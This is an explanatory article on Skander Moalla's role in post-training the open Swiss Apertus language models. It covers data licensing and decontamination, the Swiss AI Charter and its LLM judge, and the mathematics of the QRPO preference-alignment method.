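# Skander Moalla and the post-training of the open Apertus language models

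## Apertus and Skander Moalla's part in it

Apertus is a pair of large language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The models, released on 2 September 2025, are the work of three Swiss public institutions: the technical universities EPFL, in Lausanne, and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It needs further training, called post-training, before it will reliably answer questions and follow instructions. Skander Moalla, a doctoral researcher at EPFL, co-led the post-training of Apertus.

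Apertus is Latin for "open". Allen (2025), in *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, described a crowded field in which Apertus would compete on openness and accessibility. Several companies release open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the values of a model's parameters after training, but the companies keep the training data private. A fully open model also comes with its data and code. EPFL's announcement of the release, *Apertus*, lists the training code, documentation of the datasets, and the weights, including copies saved partway through training, all under a licence that allows commercial use. The Swiss AI Initiative, the joint programme behind the models, says it also documents the "alignment principles". This matters for post-training because an outsider can look up which example responses the team used and the rules by which it scored others,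 whereas an outsider studying an open-weight model can usually see only its finished behaviour.

CSCS and the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, paid for the work, and the telecoms company Swisscom contributed as a partner. EPFL puts the computing time at more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, though that figure includes research on other, specialised models. A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the models had been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks limited their competitiveness. By then the partners had released a successor, Apertus 1.5, which CSCS (2026) dates to 24 July 2026.

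The team trained both original models on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the material in languages other than English. It promised to use only data that are openly available and permitted. For web pages, it judged permission by robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Builders of training sets who respect these files usually check them at the time of crawling, so later objections have no effect. The Apertus team instead applied the objections in place in January 2025 to earlier crawls, going back to 2013. If a site had blocked even one of the AI crawlers on the team's list, the team removed all its pages. This shrank one large English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and a multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion. The team also removed personal information and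 toxic text, and used only code with permissive licences. When calculating the models' error during training, it left out about 2% of the tokens, which makes it hard for a model to memorize long passages.

This rule is stricter than the one most developers follow, but it excludes only sites whose owners have objected, so a site whose owner has never heard of robots.txt counts as permitted. For the post-training data, the team went further and required an explicit licence that allows redistribution and commercial use.

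### From base model to assistant

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, treats the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" as the beginning of a document. On the web a question like this often opens a forum post, so a likely continuation is "It's my father's shirt and the stain is two days old." That is a good prediction but a useless answer, even though the training text surely contained plenty of advice on stains.

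Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by imitation. The team collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, still by predicting one token at a time. After enough examples, the most likely continuation of the wine question is an answer, such as instructions to rinse with cold water, work in some detergent and wash. SFT also gets the model used to conversations with several turns, different kinds of tasks and different levels of formality.

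However, each example in imitation training gives the model one response to copy and no information about how bad the alternatives are. A slightly clumsier wording of the same advice and a recommendation to iron the shirt with the wine still in it both count only as "not the example". Preference alignment adds the missing information by making highly scored responses more likely and poorly scored ones less likely, so someone or something has to score them.

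The score, called the reward, measures how good a response is. Suppose the plain advice about cold water gets 0.8, the same advice buried in six paragraphs gets 0.5, and the iron gets 0.1. People can't score millions of responses by hand, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human or AI preferences so that it can assign the rewards. Developers can also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses against written criteria. Apertus used an existing reward model for ordinary prompts and an LLM judge for prompts on controversial topics.

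A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and it has quirks. If it happens to favour long responses, a model that chases the reward without restraint will become long-winded. This is the reason for the reference model, the model as it stood at the start of preference alignment, from which the model in training should not drift far. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, write the aim that most alignment methods share as

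$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response and R(x, y) its reward. The model in training is π<sub>θ</sub> and the reference model is π<sub>ref</sub>; each assigns a probability to every possible response. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drift from the reference model. It is the logarithm of π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x), averaged over the responses of the model in training and multiplied by a chosen constant β.

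Suppose the reference model would give the plain wine advice, in exactly these words, once in a thousand tries, and training has raised this to once in ten. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the deduction for that response is 0.46, more than half of its reward of 0.8. A smaller β would reduce the deduction for the same shift and leave the model freer to follow the reward and its quirks.

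Apertus went through pretraining, long-context extension, SFT and preference alignment, in that order. Pretraining used sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words. The long-context extension doubled this length four times, to 65,536 tokens, or about 48,000 words. It used about 225 billion tokens, 1.5% of the number used in pretraining. SFT then turned the extended base models into assistants. Preference alignment started from the SFT models and also used them as its reference, so the penalty for departing from the reference also discouraged correcting any faults left by SFT.

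In practice the work overlapped. The team compared candidate SFT data on a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model saved after 10 trillion tokens, with a third of pretraining left. It also ended pretraining with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at a tenth of its maximum, partly so that later fine-tuning would start smoothly.

### Moalla's role

Three people led the whole project. Antoine Bosselut heads the natural language processing laboratory at EPFL and co-leads the Swiss AI Initiative. Martin Jaggi is a professor of machine learning at EPFL. Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich, was the technical lead. Caglar Gulcehre, who runs the CLAIRE laboratory at EPFL and is Moalla's doctoral adviser, was one of twelve project advisers.

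Moalla describes his part as "co-leading the post-training". The Apertus team lists him as a core member and credits 35 people, in alphabetical order, with post-training. Some of them also worked on pretraining data or on evaluation.

Some contributions can still be attributed to Moalla. The team built its post-training code on his Python Machine Learning Research Template, a project skeleton meant to make experiments reproducible, and used the open-source libraries TRL and DeepSpeed for the training itself. Moalla says he also developed an offline post-training pipeline for the 70-billion-parameter model. Offline training uses responses collected beforehand, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones while it learns.

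For preference alignment, the Apertus team used Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which fits a model to scores on responses collected in advance. Simon Matrenok is listed first on the QRPO paper, but he and Moalla share first authorship and contributed equally, according to the paper. Moalla is the corresponding author and Gulcehre the third author. All three worked on Apertus, Matrenok as another of the 35 contributors. Moalla announced QRPO on Bluesky on 15 July 2025, seven weeks before the Apertus release, as a way to do "simple LLM RL fine-tuning with rewards" on offline data. Until then, the three had reported results on models of around 8 billion parameters, and the larger Apertus model is almost nine times that size.

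The inventors of QRPO may have brought it into the project. The published record does not show who chose it over the alternatives, who set the rules for the data, or who decided how to score responses on controversial topics, so credit for those decisions belongs to the team.

### Earlier work and research aims

Moalla came to language models from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. He has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from École Polytechnique and a master's from Oxford, where he wrote his thesis on reinforcement learning with several agents. He also worked as a software engineer at Amazon and as an applied scientist at the logistics company Quincus. His doctorate seems to have changed direction. His profile at ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, gives his topic as reinforcement learning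 for education, which involves programs that model what a student knows and choose feedback for its long-term effect. His later papers are about the training algorithms themselves.

The paper most relevant to post-training is *No Representation, No Trust* by Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024). It examines why agents that learn well with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI introduced in 2017 and later used to align language models, can suddenly collapse after long training. The paper starts from the observation that an agent's data change as it learns. An agent that gets better at a video game, for example, reaches parts of the game it has never seen, so its network has to keep fitting new situations and rewards. Networks in this position tend to lose plasticity, the ability to go on learning, and can no longer fit new tasks that they could once have fitted easily.

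Moalla and colleagues traced the collapse in PPO agents to the network's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it uses to distinguish situations. Over long training, these representations lose rank, which means the network has fewer and fewer independent features. Its representations of situations that call for different actions then start to become similar.

PPO has a safeguard called a trust region, which should help by limiting how much a single update can change the probability of an action. But it applies this limit to each sampled situation separately. When two situations have nearly the same representation, an update computed for one also changes the agent's behaviour in the other, regardless of the limit there. Poor representations therefore weaken the trust region, which allows larger changes that damage the representations further. Adding a penalty on changes in the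 representations eased the collapse, which is fairly good evidence that the representations are part of the cause and not just a symptom. Moalla summarised the lesson as "training with PPO for too long makes your agent collapse". TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, recorded Moalla's presentation of the work at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver in December 2024.

Matrenok and colleagues argue for QRPO, which needs no fresh responses during training, mainly on grounds other than this problem, so it would go too far to call the method Moalla's answer to it. They argue that methods like PPO take a lot of computation because the model has to generate responses throughout training, while the simpler offline methods can only learn from comparisons between responses and discard part of the information in a score. The collapse paper also studies agents with much smaller networks and much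 longer training than a typical alignment run, so its findings may not apply to a language model.

Moalla's stated aims connect the two lines of work. He wants to scale up reinforcement learning for language models with algorithms that learn from off-policy data, meaning responses that the current version of the model did not generate. He expects this to make training more efficient and the results more diverse. He also wants to prevent "saturation", when a model stops exploring new responses or loses the plasticity to learn from them. He also worked on diversity as a student researcher at Google DeepMind in Paris, with the group that post-trains Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

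In January 2026 his website described him as a final-year doctoral candidate looking for a full-time position in Zurich, Paris or London from the autumn. In August 2026, EPFL's staff directory still listed him as a doctoral assistant in Gulcehre's laboratory and in the Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, which Jaggi leads.

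## Preparing the data: example responses, languages and scores

Post-training Apertus required example responses for SFT and scored responses for preference alignment. Most of the SFT examples came from datasets that other groups had published, so much of the work was deciding what to leave out.

### Filtering the examples

The team first checked the datasets' licences. It accepted CC-BY and Apache 2.0, which allow redistribution and commercial use, provided that the makers of the dataset had documented how they collected it. It dropped datasets with unclear licences, those limited to non-commercial use, and "share-alike" ones, which require anyone who adapts the material to release the result under the same licence. The team excluded text from Reddit and Stack Exchange for that reason. Many popular datasets combine older ones, and a permissive licence on the combined dataset doesn't guarantee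 that every component is free to use. The team therefore checked the components too, as EPFL explained in the September 2025 report, and removed any that someone had relicensed without the right to do so.

The quality check relied on judgement. The team looked at who had published a dataset, how influential it was, and whether people or language models had written it, then read samples. Invented facts, rambling answers and repeated patterns counted against a dataset. For mathematics and code, the team preferred datasets with verified solutions. An outsider can rerun the licence filter from the published rules, but would find this check harder to repeat.

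A keyword filter then removed traces of other developers, such as "OpenAI", "Anthropic" and "Open Assistant". Other developers' models wrote much of the open training data, and a model that imitates their responses may pick up their style or even introduce itself by their name. A keyword list catches only the names on it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the successor models, describes a newer release of EuroBlocks, one of the multilingual collections used for both generations. Some of its responses still contained the name of EuroLLM, a family of European models, so Xu, Turki and colleagues had other language models rewrite the responses with the Apertus identity.

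The last step was decontamination, the removal of benchmark questions from the training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model that has already seen them can score well without having the ability they are meant to test. The team first flagged every training prompt that shared eight consecutive tokens with a benchmark prompt. Unrelated prompts can also share that many, since many mathematics problems open with the same stock phrase, so the team then measured how much the two prompts had in common overall. They used the Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm, which finds the longest stretch that two texts share, then repeats the search on either side of it. The team ignored stretches of fewer than five tokens and added up the lengths of the rest. If the total was more than half the length of the benchmark prompt, they removed the training example.

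One training example asked, in English, for a simpler form of this fraction:

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{108}+2\sqrt{12}+2\sqrt{27}}$$

A benchmark contained the same problem with the instruction in Urdu. The fraction is the same in both versions and makes up most of the prompt, so the match is 0.62, above the limit of 0.5. The team found hundreds of translated benchmark problems in this way. A method that compares digital fingerprints of whole texts would have missed the Urdu version.

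The rule catches the Urdu example because mathematical notation stays the same in translation. A history question translated from English into Urdu shares almost no tokens with the original, so the rule would find it only if the benchmark also had an Urdu version. The rule also produces false positives, and their number varies considerably between datasets. When Xu and colleagues applied the same threshold for Apertus 1.5, they inspected 100 of the 9,114 flagged samples in one multilingual collection and estimated that 71% were translations of benchmark questions. In EuroBlocks, almost everything the rule removed was unrelated to any benchmark. They kept the threshold despite this loss of data.

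### What the filters cost

To measure the effect of filtering, the team fine-tuned a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, saved after 10 trillion tokens, on three versions of Tulu 3, an open post-training mixture from the Allen Institute for AI. The first was the original, the second was decontaminated, and the third was both decontaminated and filtered by licence. The scores below come from the revised report that EPFL and its partners published in July 2026, except for the row without MMLU, which is calculated from those scores.

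| Score | Original Tulu 3 | Decontaminated | Decontaminated and licence-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 benchmarks | 0.470 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| MMLU | 0.542 | 0.538 | 0.391 |
| MMLU, strict | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.253 |
| Average without the two MMLU scores | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.456 |
| Average of 6 multilingual benchmarks | 0.476 | 0.474 | 0.456 |

(The 2025 report gave averages of 0.442, 0.443 and 0.417 for the same three runs. Those are in fact the scores on a single benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social bias.)

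Decontamination made almost no difference. The licence filter lowered the average score by about 7%, and all of that loss comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. With the strict filter, the MMLU score was 0.253, about what random guessing would give with four options per question. The filter's effect on other tests was mixed. The score for avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) rose from 0.486 to 0.518, while the one for recognising implicitly toxic statements (ToxiGen) fell from 0.642 to 0.598.

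Leaving out some fine-tuning examples probably made the model less reliable at putting its answers in the expected format. It is unlikely to have erased what the model had learned from 10 trillion tokens. The gap between the ordinary and strict MMLU scores, which presumably reflects how rigidly each treats the format, grew from 0.025 to 0.138. On Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the test, the model's score fell only from 0.529 to 0.500. A plausible cause is the removal of Flan v2, a large collection of academic tasks with many multiple-choice questions, which the team excluded from its preference data because of its licence. If so, this matters to anyone who needs answers in a fixed format, but an openly licensed set of multiple-choice exercises might fix the problem.

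The team called the loss a trade-off it accepted for responsible development. It is hard to say how large the loss was for Apertus itself, because the experiment used another group's mixture on an unfinished model. The scores also lack error margins, so differences as small as that between 0.470 and 0.466 may be noise.

### The mixture and its languages

The team reached the final SFT mixture after eight rounds of revision, testing on the benchmark suite after each. This is a milder form of fitting a model to its tests, and decontamination doesn't prevent it, but the team also set aside some benchmarks that it didn't use in its decisions. The itemised table lists 4,184,087 examples in the mixture, while the running text of both reports gives about 3.8 million. Neither report explains the difference.

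| Category | Examples | Share | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 1,432,107 | 34.2% | SmolTalk2, conversations in 8 languages (1,273,789) |
| Regional | 943,427 | 22.5% | WikiQA, questions and answers from Wikipedia (883,513) |
| Finance and web | 544,975 | 13.0% | The-Tome (544,975) |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 485,526 | 11.6% | Llama-Nemotron mathematics (200,000) |
| General instructions | 400,364 | 9.6% | WildChat, people's conversations with ChatGPT (298,556) |
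| Code and tool use | 377,688 | 9.0% | Llama-Nemotron code (200,000) |

The developers advertise post-training data in 149 languages, but the coverage is very uneven. The eight languages of SmolTalk2 average about 159,000 conversations each, while all the dedicated African-language sets together contain 7,339 examples. Swiss German, the everyday speech of most people in Switzerland, has 6,179, and Romansh has 46,170. The "regional" category is large only because of WikiQA, which makes up 94% of it. The Romansh, African and Swiss-German sets make up 1.4% of the whole mixture. For many of the 149 languages, then, the model must combine assistant behavior learned from better-covered languages with whatever it learned of the language in pretraining.

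Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, received far more attention than its roughly 60,000 speakers would suggest. It has six written varieties: the supraregional standard, Rumantsch Grischun, and the regional Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader. The team built a set of 46,923 examples, which it believed to be the most extensive Romansh resource for training language models. For the sentence translations, it matched sentences from existing translated texts using a model that represents sentences as vectors. It kept pairs in which each sentence was the other's closest match, then used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to remove poor matches.

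Much of the set is simple. About 29,000 examples are dictionary entries, and in another 16,300 the model has to name the variety of a given sentence (the German prompt for this task contains two grammatical mistakes). Only about 1,500 are translations of whole sentences, plus 139 that people translated. The only Puter examples are 3,000 naming tasks, so the set gives the model no practice in writing Puter. Vallader has 88 translated sentences.

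According to Xu and colleagues, the first Apertus models had trouble keeping to one variety of Romansh when translating from German. For the successor, they added 5,000 examples per variety by back-translation. They machine-translated genuine Romansh texts into German, then trained the model to turn the German back into the original. Any translation errors are therefore in the German prompt, while the text the model learns to imitate is authentic Romansh. By contrast, the set for African languages stayed at 7,339 examples, and the Swiss-German set shrank to 2,674.

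### Prompts and responses for preference alignment

The preference prompts came mainly from the data for OLMo 2, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute. The team again removed prompts that failed its rules on crawling and licences. It then split the remaining prompts into two groups so that it could score answers to contested political and moral questions by a different standard from answers about arithmetic.

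Qwen3-32B sorted the prompts by rating how far the answer to each would depend on ideology, from 0 for the capital of France to 3 for whether parents may take their children out of certain lessons. The team had tried four models with four versions of the instructions and checked the results against 800 labels from volunteers at EPFL and ETH Zurich. The best combination was right 73% of the time and the worst 59%. Since the team used the same labels to choose the best of the 16 combinations, 73% probably overstates its accuracy slightly.

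The volunteers also disagreed about which prompts were controversial. When choosing only between controversial and not, two of them gave the same label 66% of the time, and all of them agreed on only 52% of the prompts. A better classifier would therefore have had no firm standard to meet. Some prompts counted as controversial for reasons other than ideology. One published example is a request to flood online forums with misleading claims about vaccines, where the issue is whether the model should refuse.

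The team expanded the controversial group with prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection built to provoke toxic responses, and from PRISM, a study in which people from many countries talked to language models about values and controversial subjects. This gave 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones, with the latter making up 16% of the total.

Most of these prompts are probably in English, although the developers give no breakdown by language. All the ordinary prompts come from the OLMo 2 data, and EPFL's comparison table marks OLMo 2 as having no multilingual focus. PRISM's participants mostly wrote in English. PolygloToxicityPrompts is multilingual, but it contributed only to the smaller group of prompts. So although over a third of the SFT mixture is explicitly multilingual, the training that refined Apertus's tone, honesty and refusals was probably mainly in English.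 The developers list multilingual preferences as future work, and the prompts for Apertus 1.5 come from a newer collection that includes multilingual chat.

Five outside models wrote responses: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen 3 14B and Qwen 3 32B. For an ordinary prompt, each wrote one response under its default instructions and another under a randomly chosen instruction to be truthful, helpful or honest. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote one more in the role of an assistant that follows the Swiss AI Charter, the project's statement of principles. The SFT version of Apertus added ten. Each ordinary prompt therefore had 21 responses to score, about eight million in all. Training used two responses per prompt.

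To get a range of viewpoints on controversial prompts, the team had the same outside models answer in character as people from PersonaHub, a collection of invented personas, and told them to keep to each persona's background and worldview. The team completed the set with the Charter persona and ten responses from the SFT model.

### Two ways of scoring

The reward model for ordinary prompts was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers had further trained Llama 3.1 8B on 26 million pairs of responses that people and AI systems had selected together, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. In the summer of 2025 it ranked near the top of reward model benchmarks. The team saw little reason to expect that countries would differ on what counts as a correct or helpful answer on most topics.

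The team expected preferences to differ between countries on controversial topics, because research with the PRISM data had shown that they vary considerably. It therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. The Charter has eleven articles with three to nine clauses each. Some, such as those on clear writing, verified facts and preventing harm, would suit an assistant anywhere, while others, such as the one on fair collective decisions, are closer to Swiss political tradition. Article 10, on human agency, requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans". It also rules out any form of self-preservation or power-seeking, and calls for responses that prevent unhealthy dependence on the system. The SFT mixture already included 226 examples based on the Charter.

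Qwen3-32B served as the LLM judge. It received the full text of the Charter, the prompt and a response, with the instruction to rate the response from 1 to 9 and give only the number. The team did not simply take the number that came out. It used the probability p(k) that the judge assigned to each possible rating k and calculated the average:

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

If the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 6, 0.6 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.2. Another response whose most likely rating is also 7 might score 6.8, so the average distinguishes responses that would tie if scored in whole numbers. The judge then compared the five best responses in pairs, a method that had done slightly better in tests but takes more computation.

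In those tests, Qwen3-32B made a good response worse step by step, each time adding a fault such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or bad grammar. The team then checked whether the judge's scores reflected the decline. The tests were easy because the instructions asked for obvious faults. They also tested general quality, so a judge could pass them and still be poor at assessing whether an answer about immigration is neutral or respects autonomy.

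The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the Charter, recruiting them through the survey platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. The results include only the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Participants read each article in full and said to what extent chatbots should follow it. Leaving out neutral answers, EPFL reports average agreement of 97.3%, although the eleven rates in its table average 96.4%. The article on staying within professional limits, for example by not giving licensed medical or legal advice, had the lowest rate, at 92.6%. If neutral answers count as a lack of agreement, average agreement is about 91%.

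Few of the people surveyed objected to any article of the Charter, but this doesn't establish the developers' conclusion that it "captures shared Swiss values". Hardly anyone would oppose accurate answers or the prevention of harm, and disagreement tends to start when such principles conflict in a particular case. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first, with preventing harm and human agency also near the top. Collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the eleven articles, ranked among the lowest. Most importantly, respondents judged the principles without seeing any responses from Apertus, so their approval doesn't cover how Qwen3-32B applied the Charter or how the trained model behaves.

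The scores for controversial prompts therefore depend heavily on Qwen3-32B, which identified those prompts, generated some of the responses and scored all of them. If it is biased towards its own style or opinions, its responses and those of the two related Qwen models would score too high, and training would push Apertus towards that style or those opinions on the subjects where the team wanted responses to reflect Swiss values. The Charter and the judge's instructions are public, so anyone can repeat the scoring with a different judge and see how much changes. But nobody outside Alibaba can trace a bias in Qwen3-32B to its source, because its training data are private. The test with degraded responses would not expose such a bias either, because Qwen3-32B generated the degraded versions.

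## Training on the scores with QRPO

For SFT, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model in batches of 512 examples with a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the 70-billion-parameter model in batches of 1,024 with a rate of 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Both rates fell steadily during training. Examples could be up to 4,096 tokens long, a sixteenth of the models' maximum. The team used the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) as in pretraining, AdEMAMix.

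Preference alignment then had to use the scores from the reward model and the LLM judge. One way is online reinforcement learning, with PPO or a newer algorithm called GRPO. This makes full use of the scores, but it takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating new responses as it learns. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the original technical report on Apertus, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) add that these methods need careful tuning.

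Many developers therefore prefer Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. DPO takes less compute and is more stable, but it doesn't account for how much better the preferred response is. If the plain advice on the wine stain scores 0.8, DPO uses the pair in the same way whether the rejected response scores 0.5 or 0.1.

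DPO can also make both responses less likely. Its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) depends on the gap between the two, which widens even if the preferred response loses some probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. The lost probability may go to responses that nobody has scored.

### A target for every response

QRPO starts from the same aim as most alignment methods, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift from the reference model. For a single prompt x, some algebra turns this quantity into

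$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) doesn't depend on the model in training. The second term subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only if the model in training matches π*, so π* is the best possible model. It is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by e<sup>R/β</sup> and divided by the partition function Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

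Suppose the reference model had only three answers to the wine question and gave each a third of the time: the plain advice (reward 0.8), the long-winded version (0.5) and the iron (0.1). With β at 0.1, the multipliers are about 2,981, 148 and 2.7, and Z is their average, 1,044. The optimal model gives the plain advice 95% of the time, the long-winded version 5% and the iron less than 0.1%.

A real model has too many possible responses to sum over. Estimating Z from a sample doesn't work well either, because a rare response with a very high reward can contribute more to the sum than all the others combined. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard bell curve and β is 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10<sup>40</sup> samples.

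Rearranging the formula for π* shows why Z matters:

$$R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

When Z is known, the left side gives the amount by which the probability of any single response should rise or fall, and training can fit the model to that number. DPO avoids needing Z by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. Both contain the same Z, so it cancels. DPO therefore needs pairs of responses, and it determines only the difference between their changes in probability.

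QRPO keeps the equation and changes the reward. It replaces the original score with the quantile reward, the share of the reference model's own responses to the prompt that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big\{R(x,y')\le R(x,y)\big\}$$

Whatever the original scores look like, the quantiles of the reference model's responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the responses are in the bottom tenth, another tenth are in the next, and so on. The sum over all possible responses therefore becomes a simple integral:

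$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

Z is now the same for every prompt and depends only on β. This requires scores fine-grained enough that ties are rare, as they are with a reward model. Matrenok and colleagues derive QRPO separately for rewards that can take only a few values.

Training then minimises a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

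Each response has its own target, so QRPO doesn't need pairs. The responses can come from people, other models or the reference model.

A drawback of quantiles is that they keep the order of the scores but not the distances between them. If the reference model answers a prompt almost perfectly every time, its slightly weaker answers still get low quantiles, and if it always answers badly, the least bad answer still gets a 1. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that the new distribution of rewards may not suit every task. They show that one can apply a further function to the quantile and still calculate Z, though the one alternative they mention trying, a logarithm, did slightly worse. They also acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the model is much better than its reference, and suggest updating the reference model to address this.

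### The settings for Apertus

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the same small change per token adds up to a much larger change for a long response than for a short one. The Apertus team followed the Tulu 3 models in adjusting for this. Everywhere in the loss, it divided β by the number of tokens in the response, |y|:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(R_q(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log Z_{\mathrm{norm}}-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

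$$Z_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\left(e^{|y|/\beta}-1\right)$$

The team set β to 5, which gave an average effective value (β/|y|) of about 0.03, the value for a response of about 167 tokens.

The team did not publish a calculation of this setting's effect, but it follows from the published formula. With an effective β of 0.03, β log Z is about 0.895. Subtracting this from a response's quantile and dividing by 0.03 gives the target for log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>). Suppose a response to the wine question is compared with ten from the SFT model, which serves as the reference.

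| Reference responses that score no higher | Quantile | Target log ratio | Target probability relative to the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | +3.5 | 33 times as high |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 1.2 times as high |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 24 times lower |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −13.2 | about 520,000 times lower |
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −23.2 | about 11 billion times lower |

Only responses above roughly the 89th percentile should become more likely. This fits the optimal model, which according to Matrenok and colleagues behaves roughly like one that writes 1/β + 1 responses and returns the one with the highest score. For an effective β of 0.03, that is the best of about 34, and most of the SFT model's responses would almost never score highest among that many.

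The targets at the bottom of the table require only a modest change in each token's probability. Over 167 tokens, a target of −23 means making each token about 13% less likely on average. The learning rates were very low, at 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for the smaller model and 1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for the larger, respectively a tenth and a twentieth of those for SFT, so the models may have stopped well short of these targets.

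The cut-off also depends on length. The effective β is 0.1 for a response of 50 tokens and 0.01 for one of 500. Matrenok and colleagues give cut-offs of 0.77 and 0.95 for these values, so a longer response has to beat more of the reference responses before training makes it more likely.

### Which responses the model trained on

For each ordinary prompt, the team drew one of the two training responses from those that scored higher than all ten of the SFT model's responses, and the other from those that scored below the 20th percentile of the ten. The first therefore had a quantile of 1 and the second a quantile of at most about 0.2, so the middle rows of the table hardly matter for these prompts.

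The team chose this rule because, in preliminary experiments, the quality of the training responses made little difference within a reasonable range, though the best and worst responses had a slight advantage. The rule also ensured a mix of responses from stronger models and from the SFT model.

The main argument for using scores directly is that they contain more information than a verdict of better or worse. If nearly every quantile is either 1 or close to 0, most of that extra information is lost before training starts, and so is much of what distinguishes QRPO from DPO. The remaining difference is that QRPO sets a separate target for each response, while DPO only widens the gap between the two responses in a pair.

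Even with separate targets, both responses can become less likely. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on a dataset of pairs, the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β at 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With β at 0.01 or lower, both became less likely, because even 0.91 was below the cut-off. The Apertus rule avoids this problem by choosing preferred responses with a quantile of 1, which is above the cut-off for any β.

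Training puts more weight on the bad responses than on the good ones. At the start, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the error for a response is its quantile minus the cut-off. With an effective β of 0.03, the error is about 0.1 for the good response and between −0.7 and −0.9 for the bad one. If the two responses are equally long, the bad one therefore counts about seven or eight times as much in the first update. Even with a milder imbalance, Matrenok and colleagues saw preferred responses become less likely at first, before the model learned to tell the two kinds apart.

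The rule also means that training was never meant to make any of the SFT model's ten responses more likely, because none of them can beat all ten. On ordinary prompts, every response it was meant to make more likely came from a Llama or Qwen model, while many of the discouraged ones were Apertus's own. Preference alignment was thus, to a considerable extent, a second round of imitation, in which a reward model picked the examples and Apertus also learned from bad ones.

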